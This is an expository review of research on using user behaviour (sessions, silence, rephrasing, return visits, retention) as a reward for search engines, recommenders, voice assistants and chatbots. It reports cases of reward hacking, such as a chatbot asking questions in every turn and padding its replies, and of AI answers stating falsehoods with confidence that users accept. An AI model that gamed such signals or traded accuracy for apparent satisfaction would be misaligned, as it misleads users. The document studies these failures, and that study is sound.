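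Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22,000. If frustration then cuts each person's sessions to eight, the total falls to 17,600. Sessions per user falls as it should when search gets worse, but the query count rises at first. Bing did not rely on sessions per user alone. *Introduction and Motivation*, a later textbook chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes a combined measure that weighs revenue against sessions per user and other signs of a good experience.

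Like retention, sessions per user can't be used to label a single answer. The metric also depends on what users notice. The Bing bug led people to search again because they could see that the results were poor.

### AI summaries and the end of the session

In 2024, Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the links on many results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data that 900 US adults shared for March 2025. These adults ended their browsing session on 26% of the pages with an AI summary and 16% of the pages without one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one. On pages with a summary, they clicked a source cited in it only 1% of the time.

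Pew treated a session as over once the user left the browser for at least five seconds, so a quick switch to another app may have counted. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some users may have seen something different in March.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that Google tends to show summaries for longer searches and for questions, and people may leave sooner after those searches anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the Pew data, controlling for the type of query and each user's habits, and the difference remained. They estimated that the odds of ending a session were 1.6 to 1.8 times as high with a summary for most searches, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as high for searches that began with a question word. They don't claim that the summaries caused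 people to end their sessions.

Neither analysis measured satisfaction or correctness. The extra departures could be good abandonment on a large scale, or people could be leaving with answers they should have checked. Separating these explanations would take experiments comparing AI search with ordinary search on questions with known answers.

Some evidence suggests that the second possibility deserves attention. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. An unsupported claim may still be true, so this is not an error rate. But if users open a cited source about once in a hundred visits, as they did in the Pew data, very few will notice when a source doesn't support a claim.

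### Predicting satisfaction with an AI answer

The older rules for interpreting user behaviour also work less well on pages with AI summaries. In ordinary search, a click followed by a long visit suggests success. Below an AI summary, it may mean that the summary left out what the user needed, or that it interested her enough to read more. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how informative the old signals still were.

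Users of a commercial search engine gave 6,589 ratings of its AI overviews, from 1 to 5, through a pop-up questionnaire. In a separate laboratory study, 31 people rated the overviews for 554 queries. In the commercial data, a rule based on clicks and rephrasing had a correlation of only 0.18 with users' ratings, while a rule based on the length of visits reached 0.29.

Their own method uses a language model that reads the query, the overview and a list of the user's actions, such as viewing the overview for 42 seconds and then sending another query. The model explains what each action suggests, marks it as positive, negative or neutral, and then predicts the user's rating. Training rewarded the model more the closer its prediction came to the real rating. It also rewarded the model for marking the most influential actions the same way a larger model had, in cases where the larger model had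 predicted the rating correctly.

This raised the correlation to 0.46, the highest of any method tested. That still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the predictions were off by about 1.1 points on average on a five-point scale. The model predicted satisfaction only roughly, even with the full text, the user's actions and thousands of real ratings to learn from.

All three behavioural studies used satisfaction as their standard, not the correctness of the answer. Users rated their own satisfaction in the study by Wang, Shi and colleagues, in Williams and colleagues' laboratory study, and in Hassan and colleagues' set of whole tasks. Outside judges estimated it for the query pairs and the crowdsourced data. A user who happily accepted a falsehood would therefore count as a success in all three studies.

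Wang, Shi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how satisfaction relates to accuracy, because they compared users' ratings with automatic scores for the quality of the text. In the commercial data, four scores for whether an overview was faithful to its sources had correlations of just 0.03 to 0.08 with satisfaction, while three scores for whether it addressed the query had correlations of 0.23 to 0.32. A language model's rating of correctness had a correlation of 0.29, about the same as its rating of clarity (0.26), but in the laboratory data the correlation for correctness was only 0.07.

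These numbers are consistent with the worry that users reward answers that seem to address their question, whether or not the sources support them, but they don't establish it. Automatic scores contain errors, which would weaken any correlation, and the researchers had no reference answers to check the overviews against.

As a next step, Wang, Shi and colleagues propose using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training AI overviews. Their predictor uses the overview's text, a kind of input that Williams and colleagues kept out of their classifier to prevent gaming. Its predictions also depend heavily on that text. Before any special training, removing the text from the laboratory data cut the correlation from 0.41 to 0.17, while removing the user's behaviour cut it to 0.29. In the commercial data, the two mattered about equally. An overview system trained on this reward could therefore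 raise its score by writing in whatever style the predictor associates with satisfied users, even if users behaved exactly as before.

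## What did recommender systems learn from users who leave and users who return?

Social feeds and video services usually count another minute of watching as success and leaving as failure. *A Model-based Multi-Agent Personalized Short-Video Recommender System* (2024) describes total watch time as typically the main goal, with the number of videos watched per session as another sign of satisfaction. By those measures, a viewer who finds what she wanted in the first video and closes the app has had a poor session.

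*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 experts from large platforms and universities. It defines engagement as any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, commenting or watching. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Software estimates how likely the user is to take each action on an item, then puts the items with the highest weighted totals at the top. Ranking this way increases the time people spend on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months.

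Results from recommender platforms don't carry over directly to assistants, because a developer who rewards the absence of a follow-up message wants the conversation to end. But platform and assistant developers both assume that users' behaviour reveals their preferences, and recommender researchers have found several ways in which that assumption fails.

### When people do what they would rather not

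Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so that any harm comes from misreading their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Each user in their model has two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The considered one, "system 2", decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to stay whenever system 1 isn't hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities matter:

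- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which they call "moreishness".

If she opens the app, the expected number of items she consumes, $T$, and her expected net benefit, $S$, are

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

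The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wants. The second covers the overrun, when she gets nothing from the items and loses $W$ on each. The platform sees only $T$. Here are some invented figures, with $\bar v=3$ and $W=1$:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
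| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

Session length doubles in both middle rows, but the user's benefit doubles in one and halves in the other. If $p$ rises above 0.80, she expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stops using it and her sessions drop from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

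Maximising session length comes close to maximising the user's benefit when no content strongly tempts users to keep going and all of it is about equally valuable. But long sessions can be bad even for users who aren't acting on impulse, for example if they watch a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. An assistant could likewise stretch a simple task over many turns, and a no-follow-up reward would discourage that.

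With a factual question, the impulse may instead be to leave, because accepting the first plausible answer takes less effort than checking it. The model doesn't cover this case, but the difficulty would be the same, because the log would record only that the user left.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far people's behaviour on Twitter (now X) differs from what they say they want. They collected the data in February 2023 and published the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (PNAS Nexus, March 2025; preprint 2023).

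Researchers used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each of 806 US users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary).

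| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But participants said they only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to the chronological ones, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted overall, and it was misleading for political tweets.

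Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so stated preferences have their own bias. The study didn't check whether tweets were accurate, and it had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

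More recent data from X show a similar gap. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 US users in autumn 2024 and had a language model label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted.

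Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies hardly matched them, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to object. Yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this weighting leads the algorithm to show people more of what they object to, though they haven't tested that explanation. Rewarding a chatbot for any reply would likewise reward it when users reply to object.

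### Return as a reward

In the two-system model, users decide whether to open the app according to their considered preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how many people visit and how often, as well as how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish, meaning hard to stop consuming.

Two experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe fit this idea. Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users. The change mostly affected clickbait and pages built to carry ads. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

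Dupret and Lalmas (2013), in *Absence time and user engagement*, measured quality by absence time, the gap between a user's sessions, since a shorter gap suggests a more satisfied user. They tried it on Yahoo! Answers, a site where people answered each other's questions. Chakraborty, Radlinski and colleagues, in *On Correlation of Absence Time and Search Effectiveness*, applied it to 21 experiments on a search engine and found that it agreed with expert analysts in 14. This is weak evidence, because if each verdict was simply "better" or "worse", coin flips would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Users also tended to return sooner after sessions with more queries and clicks, which can be a sign that a search is going badly.

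A more direct test is to make a product worse and see whether people stay away. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) ran this test for 47 days on 2.2 million users of a search engine, giving half of them results from an older, worse ranking system. Among these users, sessions per user, a measure Bing had adopted because satisfied users come back, rose for the first three days. The eventual drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, users with the worse results were active on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for the others.

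The effect looks small partly because many people never saw a bad page. Song and colleagues also followed about 5,000 users who first encountered a clearly worse page after the third week. Their daily sessions soon fell by 5%, and at the low point were 20% below those of comparable users. Their searches for a known website, such as Facebook, became up to 40% more common than in the comparison group, apparently because these users no longer trusted the engine with harder questions. A retention measure would not detect that loss of trust in users who kept coming back.

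Some recommender systems now train on return directly. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe one at the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Whenever a user requests more videos, the system predicts eight reactions to each candidate, such as watch time, likes and follows, and shows the six videos with the highest weighted total. Reinforcement learning chooses the eight weights. It tries to minimise

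$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,T(s_i)$$

where $T(s_i)$ is now the time between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next. With $\gamma=0.95$, each later gap counts 5% less than the one before.

In a live experiment, Cai and colleagues compared this system with a standard automated search for good weights. After about 100 days, the new system's users opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was up 0.053% and seven-day retention was up 0.063%. Gains of this size are normal in this field. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) reports overall next-day retention gains of 0.015% and 0.002% from a live test on a large video platform.

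*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports larger gains in seven-day retention, of 0.67% and 0.36% in two live tests, from distinguishing signals of real interest from signals on videos that users merely tolerated. Sitting through a video, like not replying to an answer, is weak evidence that the user liked it.

### Which answer brought the user back?

A user who returns on Thursday may have seen a hundred videos on Tuesday. Cai and colleagues compare the problem to the board game Go, where a player learns the result only after many moves. They list three further difficulties:

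- People return, or don't, for reasons unrelated to the app, such as events in the news.
- Heavy users come back whatever they see, and habits differ between weekdays and weekends.
- The reward arrives hours or days late, by which time the system has changed.

They deal with the first problem by dividing the actual gap by a predicted one, so the system learns mainly from gaps that differ from the prediction. They train separate systems for heavy and light users, and give less weight to old choices that the current system would be unlikely to make. A second model, called a critic, estimates how long the user will stay away after each choice, which spreads the delayed signal back over the session.

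That still wasn't enough to learn efficiently, so Cai and colleagues added watch time, likes and other interactions as an immediate reward. The reward therefore again included the short-term engagement that measuring return was meant to correct. The system also assigns credit to a set of weights, so it doesn't identify which video brought a user back. Cunningham and colleagues say that even choosing such weights to maximise retention is an unsolved statistical problem. Experiments can cover only a few combinations of weights, and ordinary logs mix the effect of the feed with differences between users.

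Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins, avoids part of the problem by rewarding a narrower kind of return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system that learns whether users go back to the particular Pins they saved. In a two-month experiment with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. An assistant's developer could record when a user reopens an old answer. This would show which answer the user returned to, but users have just as much reason to reopen a false answer they believe as a true one.

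### Does return repair the flaw in silence?

Return rates can add information about accuracy if users discover errors after they leave. Suppose users later discover 20% of the errors they missed at first and blame the assistant for half of those. For the other half, they blame themselves or have forgotten where the claim came from. If blaming the assistant makes a user 10 percentage points less likely to return, an error missed at first lowers the return rate by an average of 0.20 × 0.50 × 10, or one percentage point.

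A one-point drop in return rates after wrong answers would be very hard to detect. If 60% of users return after a correct answer and 59% after a wrong one, an experiment would need about 38,000 users in each group to find the difference reliably, by a standard rule of thumb, and someone would have to know which answers were wrong. In the earlier comparison of styles, 30% of users who saw no error followed up on a hedged answer, compared with 10% for a confident one. Detecting that difference would take only about 60 users per group. A developer who rewarded both silence and return would therefore get a much clearer signal against hedging than against errors.

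Discovering an error can also bring a user back. If the woman with the wrong spreadsheet formula notices the mistake the next morning and asks the assistant to fix it, a next-day retention measure counts her return as a success. Something similar may explain why sessions rose at first when Song and colleagues made search results worse. A retention measure penalises an error only if the user finds it, blames the assistant and then uses the assistant less.

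Return is a better signal of value for entertainment than for factual answers, because a viewer can usually judge a video by watching it. She may watch too many, but afterwards she knows whether the time was well spent. Kleinberg and colleagues' model relies on this, since it assumes that a user's considered self can accurately estimate what she gets from the app. With a factual answer, her considered self may be just as mistaken as her impulsive one. A user who believes a false answer about a drug's side effects will think the assistant helped her, and may return because of it. None of the retention experiments measured whether the content people returned to was true.

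Behaviour seems to be a worse guide to the quality of posts that make factual claims. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise said the conflict between engagement and quality was stronger for political and health content. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and workshop participants from two other platforms said their platforms also used different ranking rules for political and health content.

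## What did voice assistants and earlier chatbots learn from rephrasing and quitting?

*Measuring User Satisfaction on Smart Speakers* (2018) points out that people can interact with a smart speaker only by making requests, so a user's next request can serve as feedback, much as a click does in web search. A rephrased request suggests that the first attempt failed.

Between 2019 and 2022, Amazon researchers described several systems that taught Alexa from users' rephrased requests. They treated a session that ended quietly as a success. During the same period, researchers building chatbots for entertainment and companionship treated the end of a conversation as a failure.

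### How Alexa learned from a second attempt

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that rewrites a request before Alexa interprets it. If Alexa transcribes a request as "play maj and dragons", the system changes it to "play imagine dragons". It finds these rewrites automatically in three months of logs from millions of customers.

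The system splits the logs into sessions, in which each request follows the previous one within 45 seconds. It converts each request into a structured form, so that different wordings of a request for the same album count as the same request. It labels a session a failure if the user ends it by telling Alexa to stop or gives up after an error message. All other sessions count as successes, since success is defined as "the absence of failure". This is a no-follow-up signal with a 45-second window and an extra check for error messages.

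To find a rewrite for a request $s$, the system scores every request $t$ that users went on to make:

$$\Phi(t)=P(\text{success}\mid t)\cdot\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}P^{(n)}(t\mid s)$$

Here $P^{(n)}(t\mid s)$ is the chance that a user who starts with $s$ is asking for $t$ after $n$ more steps, and $P(\text{success}\mid t)$ is the chance that the session then ends successfully. The score is therefore the chance that a session starting with $s$ ends successfully at $t$. If another request scores higher than $s$, the system uses the highest-scoring request as the rewrite.

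Suppose 100 people ask for "maj and dragons" and all get an error message. Forty give up, forty say "play imagine dragons" and twenty ask for pop music instead. If 90% of the new requests succeed, "imagine dragons" scores 0.36, pop music scores 0.18 and the original scores 0. The next time the assistant transcribes a request as "maj and dragons", it will play Imagine Dragons, although 60 of the 100 people never asked for the band again.

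If the forty and the twenty had been swapped, the system would have learned to play pop music. Something similar did happen when the system learned to turn a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" into one for "Carter Four". The researchers suggest that the original request had often failed for a while, so users asked for something similar instead. The log recorded those sessions as successes.

Such mistakes were uncommon. Annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and judged 93.4% accurate. In a live test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting cut the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%. A separate model estimated that rate from the user's request and Alexa's response, so the test did not check outcomes directly. Three months after launch, rewrites that significantly improved the interaction outnumbered those that made it worse by 11.8 to 1.

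### Why it worked for songs and lights

Most of the published examples are requests to play something or change the volume. A user knows within seconds whether the right song is playing, or whether a light she asked for came on. If not, she has a reason to try again at once, and her second attempt shows the system both that the first one failed and what she wanted.

Factual questions lack these advantages. A plausible wrong answer counts as a success if the user says nothing more for 45 seconds, while telling the user that Alexa can't answer counts as a failure if they give up.

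In their 2020 system for improving how Alexa interprets requests, Park and colleagues also count Alexa's responses such as "I don't know that one" as signs of a dissatisfied user. They trained on more than 8 million pairs of a failed request and the successful rephrase that followed, assuming that the correct interpretation of the rephrase was also correct for the original.

Expert annotators then compared the old and new systems on 2,000 requests that the two interpreted differently. They preferred the new interpretation in 367 cases and the old one in 196, and called most of the rest a tie. The largest improvement was for general-knowledge requests, where they preferred the new interpretation in 77 of 200 cases and the old one in 25. For smart-home requests, the counts were 14 and 10.

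The annotators judged only whether the system had understood the request, so the general-knowledge result doesn't mean that Alexa's answers became more accurate. In one win, the old system treated a question about the weather at Mission Beach as general knowledge, and Alexa replied that there were no missions near Long Beach. The new system recognised it as a weather question. In one loss, a user asked whether a local festival was happening that day, and Alexa said it wasn't sure. The new system would have looked in the user's calendar, which the annotators considered a worse failure.

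Signs of dissatisfaction also reveal little about what went wrong. When annotators examined 1,000 apparent failures, they blamed speech recognition for 30% and misunderstood requests for 14%. In another 25%, Alexa had understood the request but responded badly. They couldn't identify the cause of the remaining 31%.

### When a correction hides the original error

Once Alexa starts rewriting a faulty request, users' reactions no longer show the fault. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "play theme", a common mistranscription that the system learns to rewrite as "play team by lorde". Users get the song they wanted and stop complaining. If the system looks only at the original request and the user's reaction, "play theme" appears to work, so the system drops the rewrite. The errors return,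 users start rephrasing again, and the system relearns the rewrite.

The opposite problem occurs when the system always records its rewrite as the user's own words. If it wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the user has to correct it, and her original request looks faulty even though only the rewrite was wrong.

To solve this, the researchers compare how well a request does with and without its rewrite, and give the rewrite more weight when it helps. They reduce its weight if the user responds with something that sounds similar, since that suggests the rewrite missed what the user meant. In nearly six weeks of live tests across six languages, the new version produced 23% to 31% fewer defects than the 2019 design. The old design also got worse as the researchers retrained it on new feedback, while the new one improved over time.

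The system can still be slow to react when a popular rewrite suddenly stops working, because the rewrite's long record of success can outweigh the new complaints. Many users may have a bad experience before the system drops it.

### When quitting became the failure

In 2017, Amazon ran the Alexa Prize, a competition for chatbots that could hold long, engaging conversations with Alexa users. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) used more than 200,000 conversations with Heriot-Watt University's entry. Amazon asked users to rate each conversation from 1 to 5, but fewer than half did, so Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon tried conversation length as a substitute. They labelled every reply in a long conversation as good and every reply in a short one as bad, then trained a model to choose between candidate replies.

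They tested whether each model could tell a reply that had drawn praise, such as "that's pretty cool", from a reply picked at random from elsewhere in the data. With equal amounts of training data, the model trained on length was right 82% of the time and the one trained on ratings 85%. The length model reached 87% when trained on more conversations, which didn't need ratings. The test was fairly easy, because a random reply will often have nothing to do with the conversation.

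Conversation length was a poor measure of whether people enjoyed themselves, as its correlation with users' ratings was only 0.11. Length correlated with both positive feedback (0.67) and negative feedback (0.49), as one would expect if longer conversations simply gave people more chances to react. The researchers also had to remove some extremely long conversations in which users kept repeating themselves, a behaviour that other Amazon researchers were using to detect failures.

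### Sentiment, laughter and questions

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, collected about 14,000 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies, then calculated and compared several rewards from them. These included the sentiment of the user's messages, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, the number of times the user typed "ha" and the number of questions the chatbot asked.

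A chatbot trained on a combination of these rewards alone asked a question in every turn and made every reply as long as possible, often in garbled English. This was reward hacking, since the chatbot could get the reward for asking questions whatever the user did. Adding a penalty for straying too far from the original language model kept the replies readable and made them more cheerful and polite.

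The researchers then trained a separate chatbot on each reward, with the penalty in place. Paid participants chatted with each one and rated it on five seven-point scales, such as fluency and empathy, for a maximum of 35. The chatbot trained on user sentiment scored highest, at 15.4. The one trained on conversation length scored 13.6, and the one trained on users' explicit votes scored 13.0, apparently because people voted too rarely. The margins of error were about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the order is uncertain.

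A larger follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), had less encouraging results. It found that the replies users voted up did not come from longer conversations. Its main trained chatbots drew more positive sentiment and laughter than the original language model, but participants rated them worse overall, at 11.3 and 12.2 compared with 16.0. The chatbots had become repetitive, perhaps because they had learned to stay within the few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in a small dataset.

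Sentiment was also no longer the highest-scoring single reward. It scored 14.4, about the same as explicit votes at 14.5. The highest score, 15.5, went to a chatbot rewarded for not repeating itself, which depends on the chatbot's own text and not on the user's reaction.

### Six labels for the same conversations

Pang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. Their data contained 3.1 million of its messages and as many from users, from August 2022 to January 2023. They labelled these messages in six ways and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies to each message, and each reward model selected one. Since the logs and the chatbot stayed the same, any difference came from the label.

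Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, looking for those that were "sensible, engaging, and friendly". In the table, preference is the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. A language model judged the other qualities, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| A reply is good if the user... | Preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
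|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| writes at least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| writes at least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| writes at least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

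Training on whether the user replied raised the average reward model score from 0.957 to 0.999, but crowdworkers liked the new replies no better than the old ones. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because a provocative remark is a good way to get an answer. With 200 replies per label, that rise is borderline by the usual statistical standards. Training on the joy label lowered the share to 8.5%, and the evidence for that drop is stronger.

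Only the 20-word and joy labels gave clearly significant improvements in how much people liked the replies. The 20-word label also made unfriendly replies somewhat more common, while the joy label made them less common. A user may write 20 words because she is interested or because she is angry, and both count as success under the 20-word label.

All six labels increased the share of replies that asked for information. A "silence is good" rule would reduce it. Rewarding a chatbot for any answer encourages it to ask questions whether or not it needs the information, and some of BlenderBot's questions were off-topic.

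Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages or words the user would send. Their models were less than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing, so they abandoned both signals.

### Thirty days on Chai

Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research ran experiments with real users over a longer period. Chai's app has a button that regenerates a chatbot's last reply. Pressing it is similar to rephrasing a request, because the user is asking for another attempt.

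The researchers trained three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether she would avoid pressing the retry button, and the third whether she would do both. For thirty days, each model chose replies for a separate group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to a group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Retention on day 30 |
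|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations, but rewarding the absence of a retry improved retention about twice as much. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide to whether people would come back. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so it isn't clear that the combined label was better than the retry label alone.

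This is good evidence for treating the lack of a complaint as approval, at least in an entertainment app. Users can tell at once whether a reply bores them, and the retry button makes complaining easy. But a user bored enough to leave may not bother to press it, in which case the retry label counts the reply as good. The combined label doesn't, because it also requires the user to continue.

Explicit praise was less useful than signs of dissatisfaction. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one trained to predict at least two stars raised it by 8.7%. The researchers concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones. Conversation length also depended on more than the text, since adding a one-second delay reduced it by 3%.

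Chai continued to use this approach. In *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the company's researchers combined three smaller chatbots that used such a reward model and compared the result with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. They concluded that their system offered "higher quality conversations", but they measured only how much time users spent in the app and whether they returned.

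### What the choice of label decided

Training on the same logs could make BlenderBot more or less controversial, depending on which reaction the researchers rewarded. On Chai, training on one signal mainly lengthened conversations, while training on another mainly increased the number of returning users. More data strengthened a label's effect without correcting the label. When Irvine and colleagues trained on continuation, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length. If they had chosen a harmful signal, the extra data would presumably have made the harm worse.

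The logs also weren't enough to judge whether an ending was good or bad, because that depended on whether the designers wanted the product to finish a task or keep people company.

These social-chatbot studies measured enjoyment, friendliness, fluency, conversation length and return visits, which suited chatbots built for entertainment, but none tested whether the replies were true. Pang and colleagues' comparison came closest to measuring honesty. It recorded how many replies were insincere, meaning deceitful, not genuine or not serious. Under the six labels, the share of controversial replies ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%, but the share of insincere ones stayed between 19% and 22.5%, close to the ordinary chatbot's 20%.

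## How often does a user's silence hide a failed answer?

Measuring how often silence hides a failure requires judging the answers independently of how users reacted. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof had AI models judge the answers in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

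Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) first separately read each conversation and tagged features such as a factual error, false confidence or a correction by the user. Opus 4.6 then used the tags to decide whether the assistant had failed and whether the user had reacted. A failure is visible if the user noticed it and reacted, for example by complaining or restating her request. It is invisible if she showed no reaction, and mixed if she reacted to some problems but missed others.

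The models found 62,557 failures, of which 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. Three kinds of invisible failure were by far the most common:

- In a *walkaway*, the conversation ends without meeting the user's need, and she leaves without saying so.
- In a *silent mismatch*, the assistant answers a question the user didn't ask, but the answer is plausible enough that she doesn't object.
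- In a *confidence trap*, the assistant states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it.

### What counts as a failure

"Failure" here includes false answers as well as answers that miss the point, leave out part of the request or are inadequate in some other way. A catch-all category, "mystery failure", covers conversations that failed for no identifiable reason. The 79% is therefore not the share of false answers that users miss.

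The failure rate also depends heavily on the method. In an earlier version of the study, from March 2026, a single Claude model tagged about 168,600 conversations, and only those tagged as not achieving the user's goal counted as failures. The failure rate was 18%, compared with 63% in the later version. The share of failures that were invisible was 78%, nearly the same as in the later version.

A developer who rewards silence needs to know something slightly different, namely how many of the conversations without a complaint were failures. The published counts allow a rough calculation:

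| | March version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with no failure | 138,923 | about 37,400 |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | 23,058 | about 49,400 |
| Share of complaint-free conversations that failed | 14% | 57% |

The two versions have nearly the same headline figure, but the absence of a complaint is fairly good evidence of success in one, while in the other it means the assistant more likely failed than succeeded. Neither failure rate seems settled. The newer method found failures in only 41.7% of a separate set of 2,000 single-exchange WildChat chats.

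### When the ending is itself the evidence

Part of the result may be circular. The annotators' instructions for spotting a walkaway include the line "the absence of a signal IS the signal" and list four cues: an unmet goal, a last answer that doesn't fully address the need, no further message from the user, and an ending without natural closure. Every logged conversation ends with no further message, and few users say thank you or goodbye, so the last two cues fit almost any chat. An annotator that counts an abrupt ending as evidence that the answer failed will find that failed answers tend to end in silence.

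The other two cues limit the problem because they require a judgement about the answer itself. But the walkaway label seems unstable between versions, even though both drew on WildChat. The March version assigned it only when the model had tagged the user as abandoning the conversation, and it applied to 5.9% of cases. In the later version, it was the most common type.

Agreement between AI annotators supports the same conclusion. The study measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

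| Label | Annotators read only the conversation | Annotators read only the shared tags |
|---|---|---|
| Any invisible failure | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Confidence trap | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Silent mismatch | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Walkaway | 0.16 | 0.81 |

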